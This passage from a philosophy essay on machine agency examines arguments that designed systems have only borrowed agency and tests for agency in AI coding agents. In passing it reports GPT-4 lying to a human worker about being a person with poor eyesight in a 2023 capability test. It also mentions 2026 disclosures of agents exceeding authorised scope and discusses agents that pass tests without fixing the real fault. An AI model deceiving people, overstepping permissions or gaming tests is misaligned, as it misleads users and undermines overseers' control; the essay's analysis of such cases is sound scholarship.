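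Szeider attributes the patterns to the models' training on human writing, which contains many projects and much speculation about machine minds. He does not regard them as signs of self-awareness. The models' own ratings do not settle the question, since different models rated the same record anywhere from 1 to 9 on a ten-point scale of experience. No run produced a request for more abilities or an attempt to continue past the end of its session. This may interest those who tie agency to self-maintenance, though the models had few means of trying.

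*OpenLife* (2026) had a similar difficulty with six language-model agents in an online chat. It counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous fifteen minutes, so a late reply could count. Spontaneous messages were rare at first and became common after the designers changed the set-up. *OpenLife* reports that it cannot cleanly separate the agents' own development from the effects of this change.

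Szeider's comparison does support the claim that something in the models must have contributed to the differences in their behaviour. All six had the same opening instructions, so these cannot explain why Opus turned to philosophy and o3 to ant trails. However, the operator's replies also varied, and each model had only three runs. To find out how much the instructions contributed, he would have to keep the model the same and vary the wording, for instance by leaving out the reference to exploration.

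On the strict reading, programs allow the test that nobody could carry out on Steward's cat. An engineer running a language model on her own computer can save its complete state, including the random numbers it will use to pick words, and restart it from there. If the computer does the arithmetic in the same order and receives the same inputs, the model will write the same words, so its earlier state and those inputs determined what it would write. If the processes in a fly's brain are deterministic, as Maye and colleagues allow, a fly restarted in this way would make the same turns again.

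## Whether being designed makes agency borrowed

Earlier conditions may determine both what a fly does and what a language model writes, but unlike the fly, the language model was built to do things for people. Many people therefore think that a machine has only derived agency, borrowed from its designer or operator. Berkich, who answered Baker's argument that machines cannot form intentions, has also set out this argument from design in detail.

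### Operating an android and programming one

*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, by Berkich of Texas A&M University - Corpus Christi, starts with an example by the philosopher Susan Wolf. Wolf distinguished reactive attitudes such as gratitude and resentment, which we take toward one another, from the objective attitude that a mechanic takes toward a car. A car that won't start may make us angry, but it would be absurd to punish it. She imagined an android that passes for human. Its programmer stays connected to it and programs its thoughts and choices from moment to moment, so nothing it does surprises him. Wolf concluded that anyone who knew this should take the objective attitude toward the android, because it only carries out its programmer's plans.

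Berkich thinks the programmer Wolf describes is really an operator. To know what the android should say next, the programmer would have to see through its cameras and hear through its microphones, like someone steering a remotely operated vehicle across the sea floor. Resentment then makes sense, because the operator is insulting you through the android, and yelling at the android is a way of yelling at the operator.

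Programming usually means writing instructions, storing them in the machine and leaving it alone. Berkich argues that if an android programmed this way behaved just like a person, we would have the same grounds for treating it as a responsible agent as we have for treating each other as one. If it behaved noticeably differently, the objective attitude might be reasonable. But this would show only that existing machines are not agents, and would leave open whether other machines could be. A general argument against machine agency needs a reason to think that even a programmed android inherits its agency.

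### Ted's gun and Ted's robot

Berkich looks for that reason in two cases. In the first, Ted, a paranoid survivalist, keeps his gun aimed at the door of his shack to kill anyone who tries to enter. After twenty hours he nods off for a moment, which frightens him, so he rigs strings and pulleys to fire the gun into the doorway whenever the door opens, and goes to bed. If the postman opens the door and dies, the strings will have killed him only because Ted set them up that way. It would make sense to send Ted, but not the strings, to a secure psychiatric hospital.

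In the second case, Ted is also a rich and brilliant roboticist. He builds R2D3, which looks like a dustbin on wheels and has three arms that end in automatic guns. It compares the faces its cameras pick out with a database of friends and treats anyone it cannot match as an enemy. When Ted opens the door himself and talks to a visitor in a normal tone, R2D3 adds the visitor to the database. This protects the regular postman, but one day he is ill and a substitute walks into the yard. R2D3, in perfect working order, kills the substitute. Berkich thinks we should scrap R2D3 for the same reason we would take down the strings, to prevent more deaths, and that Ted still belongs in the hospital.

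From these cases he draws the following argument:

1. An agent must have original agency.
2. Anything that someone designs and programs has only derived agency.
3. A thing that has only derived agency does not have original agency.
4. Someone must design and program every machine.
5. Therefore, no machine can be an agent.

If one machine designs another, Berkich adds, the second machine's agency is still derived, but at two removes.

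The cases give the second premise less support than they seem to. Suppose Ted had trained a guard dog and it had killed the substitute postman. The authorities might put the dog down to prevent another attack, not to punish it, and they would hold Ted responsible. But the dog would still have attacked the postman. If punishing R2D3 makes no sense, this shows that R2D3 is not responsible for the killing, but not that it did nothing.

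The argument also depends on what "original" means. If a thing has original agency only when no other agent gave it the power to act, the second premise is true by definition. But the first premise is then doubtful, since people could act with a power that God gave them, as Reid thought they do. If having original agency means being the source of what one does, the first premise is plausible, but the second needs an argument that a thing someone else planned could not be the source of what it does.

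### Somebody has to press the button

One possible defence is that a program only carries out what people give it. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs without human help once somebody presses a button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a replacement out of other parts and finish a car that differs from the blueprint. The person who pressed the button could not have foreseen this. Calderonio nevertheless denies that the robots decided to adapt, because they were executing a program that provided for adaptation from the beginning.

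Calderonio uses a real example from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center tested whether OpenAI's model GPT-4 could gain power and resist being shut down. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and the testers suggested that it hire a human worker online. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted the model to reason about its answer, and it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Nobody had told it to lie. Calderonio thinks the lie, like the makeshift car part, was an unforeseen step in a process that people had started.

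People also respond to outside triggers, but Calderonio points out that someone whose alarm clock goes off can stay in bed, whereas the factory cannot ignore its button. Organisms also act without a trigger, as the flies in the white drum did. If a programmer made the factory refuse some commands at random, Calderonio would attribute the refusals to the programmer's will. He also rejects the comparison between programs and children, who grow out of their parents' control, because a program needs somebody to start it, however capable it becomes.

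Unlike organisms, most programs wait for input. But engineers could remove much of this difference by making the factory begin a new cycle whenever it finished the last one, so that one press of the button kept it running for decades. Somebody would still have pressed the button, but our parents also started each of us, and we had no choice about it. Calderonio allows that a radically new design might one day let an AI system run without outside activation once it had developed far enough, so his argument does not rule out every possible machine.

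The claim that the robots only executed their program would apply to them however they started. A physiologist could likewise say that the person who stayed in bed only did what her neurons made her do. If this does not rule out that she made a decision, then executing a program does not by itself rule out that the robots made one. On the looser reading of original causation, the program is part of the robots' own organisation, and it controls what they do with the spare parts. They may still fail to be agents for another reason, such as having no beliefs or no ends of their own.

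### A robot for the twenty-fifth century

Dennett's reply to arguments like Berkich's is that natural selection built us too. He was writing about intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a mental state is about something. Many of his opponents held that a machine's states are about things only in a derived sense, because people give them their meaning. His reply applies equally well to agency.

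Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. If you leave the capsule in one place, someone may build a motorway there, so you build a giant robot to carry it. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, anticipate danger and make its own plans. It may have to compete with other people's robots or form alliances with them. Some of its projects may take a century, and another robot may persuade it to abandon you. Dennett's opponents would have to say that it never really plans or decides anything, because you built it to protect you.

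He then compares the robot with us. Richard Dawkins described all living bodies as survival machines for genes, which cannot respond quickly enough to protect themselves. If the robot's purposes are only borrowed from the sleeper, ours seem to be borrowed from our genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls that he was surprised when philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, because the biology behind it was not controversial. He accepted that our intentionality is derived and held that there is no other kind. Anyone who says the same of agency must reject Berkich's first premise, because people are agents and, on this view, have only derived agency.

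The obvious objection is that the sleeper gave the robot its task out of a desire to reach 2401, whereas neither natural selection nor our genes have any intentions to pass on to us. If derived agency belongs to someone else, ours is not derived, because there is no one else it could belong to.

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, Nanay (2006) makes a more technical version of this objection. The fact that someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles is enough to explain why that is its function. Nanay doubts that selection explains the functions of our minds and organs in the same way, for two reasons. First, Elliott Sober has argued that selection only eliminates. On his view, an animal has a useful trait because a mutation arose in its mother and she passed it on, and the death of an uncle who lacked the trait makes no difference. Karen Neander replies that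 selection can help to explain traits when it accumulates changes over many generations.

Nanay's second reason would remain even if Neander were right. We say that your heart has the function of pumping blood because selection favoured your ancestors' hearts for pumping it. This assumes that your heart and theirs are organs of the same type. We cannot establish this by shape, since a badly deformed heart is still a heart, or by common descent, since an eagle's wing and an ancient amphibian's foreleg share an ancestor but are different types of limb. Classifying both organs as hearts because they have the function of pumping blood would be circular, since that function is what we are trying to explain.

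Nanay adds that none of this shows that computers cannot think, and it does not show that they cannot act either. The rejoinder to Dennett gives us a reason to think that our agency is not borrowed, but Berkich also needs to show that an artifact's agency belongs to its designer. The sleeper's robot is a counterexample to that if it can form alliances at all. If it forms one with another robot in 2250, it is hard to believe that the sleeper formed it, since she has been unconscious for centuries and has never heard of the other robot.

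### People made to order

We can also imagine an agent with intentions designing a human being. In a 2006 book, Mele described a goddess, Diana, who lives in a deterministic universe and knows all its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she works out what would bring it about and assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) inside a woman, Mary. The zygote grows into Ernie, a rational man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie considers his reasons, judges that a certain action would be best and performs it, which causes the event Diana wanted.

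The zygote argument is that Ernie does not act freely and is not morally responsible, that he does not differ in any relevant way from ordinary people in a deterministic universe, and that they are therefore not free or responsible either. Mele does not endorse this conclusion. Someone who thinks that ordinary people are responsible even if determinism is true can accept the comparison and conclude that Ernie is responsible too.

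Pereboom reaches a similar comparison in four stages. In each, Professor Plum kills a woman called Ms White for selfish reasons, and his earlier circumstances determine that he will do so:

| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that affects his brain just before he deliberates |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him when he was too young to resist |
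| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic universe |

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. Michael McKenna answers that we could start from the fourth case, where it is far from obvious that Plum is not responsible, and work back to the first.

Both arguments concern responsibility and start from the premise that the man acts. Ernie deliberates and carries out his decision, and Plum kills White. Critics objected that Plum was not an agent at all in an early version of the first case, where the scientists controlled him from moment to moment. Pereboom revised the case so that Plum still did his own reasoning. This supports Berkich's distinction between operating and programming, because constant control threatened Plum's agency in a way that early programming did not. But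 the second case counts against Berkich's second premise, since other people programmed Plum and he still acts.

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, make the more limited claim that engineering undermines responsibility. They use Mele's theory to argue that even a robot with all the capacities of a moral agent would lack autonomy because of its history. *Artificial Moral Agency* replies that this depends on how the designer makes the robot. It holds that an agent performs an action autonomously only if the action's causal source is not something another agent did. The causal source is the earlier factor whose connection with the action would remain most stable if circumstances changed. Diana is plausibly the source of what Ernie does, since she would have planned around most changes in his surroundings. A roboticist might avoid being the source of a robot's actions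 by leaving its character to an evolutionary process that she did not steer.

Under this test, two robots with identical circuits could differ in autonomy if an engineer planned one and an undirected process produced the other. This result is odd, but it may be tolerable in a theory of blame, since we often think less badly of a cruel man when we learn that somebody made him cruel on purpose. It would be much stranger in a theory of agency, where it would mean that only one of the two robots ever moved its own arm.

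### The man from the swamp

Harry Frankfurt thought that a person's history does not matter even to responsibility. In his view, someone is responsible for an action if he wholeheartedly wants to do it and the desire fits with the rest of his character, however he came to be like that. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, disagrees. He imagines a woman who has become exceptionally kind through hard work. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, and she acts on them in the morning. Mele does not think she is responsible for what she does.

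The condition Mele defends there applies to people whose earlier values somebody has suddenly replaced, so it would not apply to a robot that had no values before its makers gave it some. Mele also declines to claim that every responsible agent must have a past. He imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with beliefs, desires and values already in place. If she is possible, she might be responsible for the first thing she does.

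Davidson's own theory implies that she is impossible. In a 1987 paper he imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and moves into his house. But Davidson denied that Swampman recognises the friends, since it has never met them. He thought that it means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts, because words and thoughts get their content partly from past dealings with the things they are about. If Davidson's theory of action is also true, Swampman does nothing intentionally.

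Many people find this hard to accept. If a second storm began and Swampman ran for shelter, it would look just like a man trying to stay dry. Its cells would also repair one another as Davidson's had, so a defender of the closure view could count it as an agent immediately.

Even if Davidson is right about Swampman, his reasons do not support Berkich. Swampman has no designer, so it cannot have borrowed its agency from one. It lacks a past in which it dealt with houses and friends, but a robot can have such a past. Mele makes a related point about "minutelings", cloned bodies that wake up with a copy of somebody's psychology and live for one minute. They have hardly any past of their own, but Mele thinks they could have beliefs even on Davidson's view, because their beliefs come from a person who acquired them in the ordinary way. If so, a mind can get its contents from someone else and still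 have thoughts.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Ted decided in advance that R2D3 should shoot strangers, but engineers often do not know how their programs will behave. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess and Go at champion level by playing against itself, and it made moves that nobody had taught it. Chai and Railton (2025) report in *Agency in Humans and AI* that its developers found it played better as they reduced the human input. But the developers still decided that it should play these games. Chai and Railton observe that people set most goals of current AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless car a destination, and that the systems are free mainly to choose the steps toward those goals.

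Berkich discusses programs that learn from rewards or develop through simulated evolution. In the argument from design, he replies that their agency derives from whoever gives the rewards or directs the evolution. Yet in his essay on Baker, he says that, strictly speaking, an evolved program has no programmer. If that is right, not every machine needs a programmer. The argument could still work without programmers if designing a learning process were enough to make the results the designer's. But teachers also design lessons and give rewards, and we still consider their pupils' exam answers the pupils' own.

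Fred Dretske thought that learning might matter in another way. He suggested that an artifact's states would at first have only the functions that engineers had assigned to them, but could acquire a meaning of their own as it learned from its surroundings. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a period of learning, when the meaning is still forming, and a later period when the machine can make mistakes. Nothing clearly marks the end of learning. This is a serious problem for Dretske's definition of error, but it does not show that learning makes no difference, since children learning their first words also have no exact moment at which practice ends.

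Berkich denies that it matters whether a machine surprises its designer. If R2D3 had unexpectedly spared the substitute postman, Berkich would have praised Ted, not the robot. He is right that surprise proves little. Dice surprise their makers without being agents, and Ernie thought his actions through himself even though Diana foresaw all of them. But we can credit both the designer and the machine, just as we can praise a teacher for her pupil's discovery without denying that the pupil made it.

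In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their AI agents had gone beyond what the developers had authorised. This shows that the developers lacked some of the control they wanted, but not that the systems had adopted goals of their own. A system might exceed its instructions because it has found an unexpected way to do its assigned task, because its training has given it some other tendency, or because somebody set up its task badly. An investigator could find out which by varying the task, the permissions and the training separately and seeing which changes altered the behaviour.

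### Goals, control and blame

The argument that design makes agency borrowed treats three questions as one. We can ask where a thing's goals came from, what controls its behaviour now, and who should answer for the results. The answers often differ:

| | Origin of the goals | Present control | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf's android | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| Ted's gun | Ted | The strings and pulleys | Ted |
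| R2D3 | Ted | Its cameras, database and program | Ted |
| A trained guard dog | Its breeding and its trainer | The dog | Its owner |
| A hired killer | Partly his employer | The killer | Both men |
| Ernie | Diana | Ernie's own deliberation | Disputed |

Only the android is under someone else's control when it acts. The strings also control when Ted's gun fires, so being controlled by its own parts when it acts is not enough to make a thing an agent, unless we count the gun as one. A causal theorist would ask whether R2D3 has beliefs and desires, and Jonas would ask whether anything matters to it, but neither question is about who built it.

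Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, separates agency from responsibility. He calls something a minimal agent if it can act but cannot be responsible, and he thinks animals and young children are minimal agents. He argues that, on a functionalist view, some existing programs are too, because they meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. Some philosophers worry that nobody would be responsible for the harm such systems do, since the systems cannot be responsible and their users neither control nor foresee each action. Köhler answers that people can be responsible for using an agent as an instrument, as they are when they use an animal.

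Calderonio similarly holds a commander responsible for activating an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person, because the commander chose to activate it and could foresee that it might make mistakes. This seems right even if he is wrong that the weapon cannot act. A man who hires a killer is responsible although the killer also acts, and Ted would be responsible for the postman's death whether or not R2D3 was an agent.

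## Whether present AI systems meet the tests for agency

A hired killer acts even though somebody else chose his goal, so the argument from design does not settle whether a machine can act. We need other tests, and we can try them on programs that engineers already call agents. Suppose some orders keep vanishing from an online shop. The owner gives a language-model system access to the shop's files and asks it to find and repair the fault. The system reads the code, runs it, searches the web for an error message, changes a few lines and runs the code again. It may continue for hours, keeping notes, before it reports that it has fixed the fault.

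In a paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton count coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor Agent among the most commercially mature systems of this kind. Companies already use these agents in software engineering and research, while robots are mostly still at the research stage or in early use.

The language model itself only produces text. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), which is about automating research in cosmology, defines an agent as a language model together with its context and its tools. The context is the information the model has received so far, and the tools are programs it can call, such as a web browser. The system draws each action, *a*ₜ, from a range of more and less probable ones:

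*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *G*, *T*, *C*ₜ₋₁)

Here π is the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. *G* is the goal, *T* the available tools, and *C*ₜ₋₁ the context just before the action. When the coding system runs the shop's code, the error message is added to the context and changes what the system is likely to do next. The model's weights, the billions of numbers its developers set by training, normally stay the same while it works.

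### Watching the system and looking inside

Dennett thought that we can predict a thing's behaviour in three ways. We take the physical stance when we predict from its physical state and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we predict from what it is for. Wong illustrates the difference with a thermostat. We could trace the current through its circuit, but it is more useful to know that its makers designed it to regulate the temperature of a room. We take the intentional stance when we attribute beliefs and desires to something and expect it to do what makes sense given them. If you know that Krisztina likes Handel, you can predict that she will buy a ticket when the opera puts on *Orlando*, without knowing anything about her brain.

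On Dennett's view, a thing is an agent if we need the intentional stance to make sense of its behaviour. The coding system seems to pass this test. If we suppose that it wants to save the orders, we can predict that it will try another repair when the first fails. Nobody could predict this by tracing its billions of weights. A pocket calculator does not pass, since supposing that it wants to get its sums right doesn't help us predict what it will do.

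Wong calls this a behavioural approach to agency and compares it to the work of a field biologist who can only watch what an unknown species does. An architectural approach is more like physiology. The researcher studies clear cases of agents to find out what inner organisation enables them to act, then looks for something similar in the new system. Davidson's theory is architectural because it requires the right mental states, and so are theories that require an organism's self-maintenance.

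Anyone who relies on behaviour is likely to find too many agents, because people attribute agency even to geometric shapes moving on a screen, as Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found in 1944. Someone who relies on architecture may find too few, by excluding a system only because it is not built like us. Wong therefore thinks that we need both, and that we would withdraw an attribution of agency if we found nothing inside the system to support it. Suppose the coding system had merely replayed steps that an engineer had recorded for this very fault. It would have behaved exactly the same way, but we would no longer think it had been trying to save the orders.

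The best-known behavioural test is Alan Turing's, in which people try to tell a machine from a human being in conversation. Wong cites a 2024 study in which people judged GPT-4, now an old model, to be human 54 per cent of the time, and real humans to be human 67 per cent of the time. But a bacterium would fail any such test, and it is unclear why an agent should have to resemble a person. Wong also sees no reason in principle why a machine would need to move a body to act, since thinking can be an action too.

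Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states. Semler thinks this is true whether a system has a belief when others can usefully interpret it as having one, as Dennett held, or when it has the right kind of internal representation. For the coding system, Semler's claim is hard to defend on Dennett's account, because we can predict many of the system's steps from the goal its owner gave it. The claim is harder to assess on the representational account, since we would have to know which of the system's internal states are about the shop and whether they guide its repairs.

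### How training could produce a goal

Some tests for agency depend on how a system came to behave as it does. Engineers train a spam filter by supervised learning, in which they show it messages, compare its classifications with the correct ones and adjust it to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a score, and the training adjusts it to score more highly over a series of steps. Fred Dretske's criteria for agency require only that a system learn to respond selectively to its inputs, which would make the spam filter an agent. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents.

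Butlin's reason is that reinforcement learning takes into account what an output leads to. A chess program may learn to give up its queen because of the position this will produce several moves later. A spam filter's classification of one message doesn't affect which message comes next, so the filter can only learn to classify individual messages better. Butlin considers this the most basic difference between agents and non-agents. He does not claim that a chess program deliberates as people do.

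Language models get both kinds of training. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) explain in *Transforming Agency* that a model first learns to predict the next word in human writing. Given "Elephants don't play", it might at first predict "purple", and the training would adjust its weights to make "chess" more likely. This resembles the spam filter's training, because the model's guess doesn't affect the text it sees next. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score its answers or reasoning steps. If they also train the coding system on whole tasks, it can learn to run a search that fixes nothing by itself but makes a later repair possible, which would satisfy Butlin's requirement.

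Training of this kind could explain why the system has a goal, but we may still be unsure what the goal is. If developers rewarded the system whenever a program passed its tests, it may have learned to make programs pass their tests, which is not quite what the shop's owner wants.

### Profiles instead of a single line

Chai and Railton think it is better to describe what kind of agent a system is than to look for one line between agents and everything else. They list seven capacities that systems can have to different degrees:

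- representing its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do
- having goals and using its resources to pursue them
- estimating the value of each available option
- choosing an option and starting on it
- planning a sequence of actions and monitoring its own progress
- learning from the difference between what it expected and what happened
- doing all this without outside control.

A motion-sensitive light switch can only start a fixed response, which Chai and Railton regard as hardly any agency. A sponge larva has more, because although it cannot plan and has only a precursor of a nervous system, it can swim toward light, dodge immediate threats and find a suitable place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when the floor is dusty has a similarly modest degree of agency. The coding system plans far better than either, but it decides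 only how to reach a goal that its owner chose.

Leonard Dung also describes agency by several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. He distinguishes minimal goal-directedness from a higher kind that contrasts with habit. Psychologists test for this difference in rats. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for food, and then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. The rats then pressed less, but Adams later found that rats with much longer training kept pressing. We could try something similar by telling the coding system, halfway through its work, that the shop has closed and nobody needs the repair. If it carried on, we would have less reason to think that saving the orders had been its goal.

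Christian List argued in a 2021 article that AI systems, like organised groups, can be non-human goal-directed agents, and that some AI systems might one day be morally responsible. The coding system is a good candidate for agency under the conditions he and Pettit set out for groups. Its notes represent the shop's code, its instructions give it goals, and it acts on both. Unlike a firm, it has no conscious directors whose understanding it can draw on.

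Profiles are useful for comparing systems, but a sceptic can accept every score in them and still deny that the machine acts. To answer the sceptic, we would need evidence that the system's goal explains its behaviour.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for that evidence in experiments. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

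Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. A piece of cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If it chooses to go left, its chance is only 0.3. An experimenter who did not know that the mouse was an agent could find out as follows:

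1. She lists the variables, which are the mouse's choice, the square it ends up in and whether it gets the cheese. She also lists what governs each of them: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese.
2. She changes one of these governing conditions, holds the others fixed and lets the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse should start going left. It should also go left if the cheese stays on the right but the ice makes it slip the wrong way three times out of four.
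3. She checks that the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the cheese's position.
4. She separates what the mouse wants from what is only a means to it. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice. It cared about its position only because of the cheese.

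Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds every agent and its goals under certain assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available, which few real mice or programs do. Without these assumptions, the procedure may mistake other things for decisions. The mouse also needs a chance to learn about each change. If it learns only from earlier trials and the experimenter changes the ice for a single trial, it will not adapt, but that is not evidence against its being an agent.

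An engineer could test the coding system in the same way. She might secretly swap two of its commands, so that the one for copying a file moved it instead. After finding the original missing, the system would probably work out what had happened and use the other command. To find out its goal, she could alter the shop's automated tests so that they passed even while orders still vanished, and leave evidence of this where the system could find it. If the system discovered that orders were still vanishing but stopped as soon as the tests passed, its goal was probably to pass the tests. If it kept working until no more orders vanished, passing the tests was only a means to fixing the shop.

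### Adapting in training and adapting in use

The thermostat is more difficult. If someone replaced the heater it controls with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, so by this test it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent.

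They conclude much the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts when actions have new effects, but the finished controller generally does not, because its policy no longer changes. They suggest that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This claim is weaker than the argument from design because it does not imply that the creator performs the agent's actions.

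The bacterium probably fails the test too. If sugar became poisonous, a single bacterium would presumably keep swimming toward it until it died. Over many generations, natural selection would favour bacteria that swam away, so the population would adapt rather than the individual.

A system can adapt in use even if its weights never change, because its policy may depend on what has happened so far. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes a language-model system that works out the hidden rules of a business database by editing an entry and checking what else changes. If it alters the quantity of an item on an order and the total also changes, it can write a rule connecting the two. It can later refine the rule, or drop it if the database starts to behave differently. After this stage, the system answers questions from its finished list of rules and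 can no longer experiment. It would have no way to detect later changes to the database, so it adapts only in the first stage.

An AI system with fixed weights may still adapt if it produces different outputs from different notes. A mouse's learning also follows unchanging rules if its neurons strengthen and weaken their connections according to fixed laws, and we would not conclude from this that the mouse never adapts.

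Which kind of adaptation should count depends on what we want to explain. We have to mention the designers to explain why a thermostat suits its purpose. But on the looser reading of original causation, the thing's own control matters, and adaptation by the designers doesn't give the thermostat any more of it. Adaptation in use is therefore better evidence that the system itself is an agent. Requiring it of every agent would be too strict, though, because a spider that spins its web by instinct is still the one spinning it, even if it couldn't adjust to a new kind of silk.

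Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, require something like adaptation during use for agency. They divide systems into three classes. Systems in the first class respond to inputs without memory. Those in the second have memory but process information by fixed rules. In the third, a system's own past activity changes the rules, and they think only these systems could be agents. They give the thermostat as an example of a system that fails this requirement.

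Their classes are harder to tell apart than they look. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although a bang-bang thermostat is one that switches its heater fully on or off. The coding system is also hard to classify, because the answer depends on whether its notes count as part of the system. The language model alone has fixed rules, but if the notes are included, the system rewrites some of its own rules while it works.

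### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we cannot avoid such choices. They use four conditions for agency, based largely on those proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009). An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. In their view, applying each condition requires a choice that is not determined by the system itself.

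In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, we could draw the boundary so that the stick is part of the person or part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions also depends on which variables we include in our causal model, as Kenton and colleagues accept. They give the example of a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good those actions will be. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different goals, but a coarser and equally accurate model contains only one.

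Goals are even less constrained. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. Researchers who try to infer a system's rewards from its behaviour meet the same problem. If every outcome has zero reward, anything the system does is optimal. Finally, we can count any change in a system's output as adaptation, or only a change in the rule that produces the output.

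Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame. Kagan and colleagues object that this would make agency a property of someone's perspective and not an objective feature of the system.

Something can be relative and still be real. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both are facts. Similarly, a language model on its own does not remember yesterday's work, but the model together with its notes can make use of it. These statements describe two different systems, so they do not conflict, and an engineer can check both. The comparison with motion is limited, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, whereas Abel and colleagues have not yet precisely defined their frames or formally proved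 their claim.

They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but a choice among several possible frames need not be arbitrary. A bacterium builds and repairs its own membrane, so nobody has to decide where it ends. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why Barandiaran's account relies on such a boundary. If an agent were an individual only because an observer picked it out, the observer would need another observer to pick it out, and so on. Some attributions of goals are also much better supported than others. The rock would not do anything differently if people began to doubt that it was a rock, so the mouse experiment gives no reason to attribute that goal to it.

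The coding system's boundary is much harder to find. The same model may be working for thousands of other customers at that moment, on computers in several places. The notes may be stored on the shop owner's machine, and she may answer the system's questions as it works. Since none of these parts builds or repairs the others, we have to decide which of them to include. Abel and colleagues are therefore right that the verdict for present AI systems depends heavily on the frame, but once we have chosen a frame, the verdict is not a matter of opinion.

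### What memory and tools change

Barandiaran, who helped write the 2009 conditions, does not think language models meet them. He and Almendros argue that a language model is not an individual in the required sense, because its own activity did not produce it and does not directly affect it. They also argue that it has no norms or goals of its own, and that it is at most partly the source of its interactions with its surroundings, because it waits for a prompt and stops when it has answered. They describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks" without meaning to belittle it, since they think it can have a deeper effect on how people act than earlier tools had.

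Some writers compare a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his plans. Engineers give language models similar aids. They add a memory that lasts between steps, have the model plan before it starts and check its own work, connect it to tools, and sometimes have several models work together.

Some of these additions weaken the case against agency. The coding system consults its own notes, so its earlier work affects what it does later. It also runs searches that nobody asked for and can keep working for hours, so it is more clearly the source of what it does than a chatbot that answers one question. But as in Szeider's study, another program has to call the model again after each step. The notes also may not make the system an individual, because they record what it has done but don't help produce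 or maintain the model or the computers it runs on.

Planning and checking its own work do not give the system its own standards. It can discover that a repair has failed, but the failure matters because the owner wants her orders back. The system loses nothing if she loses the business. Jaeger and his colleagues appeal to this difference when they argue that nothing can be relevant to a machine with nothing at stake. An engineer could add more memory and better tools without giving the system a stake in the outcome.

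Barandiaran and Almendros also worry about reliability. Without a person to correct it, a system may let small errors accumulate until the cake mixture contains eggshells and ends up in the fridge instead of the oven. A system with an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each step right would complete a 100-step task without an error only about 13 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). A coding system can improve on this by running tests and correcting its mistakes. But someone who bakes a terrible cake has still baked it, so reliability is a separate matter from agency.

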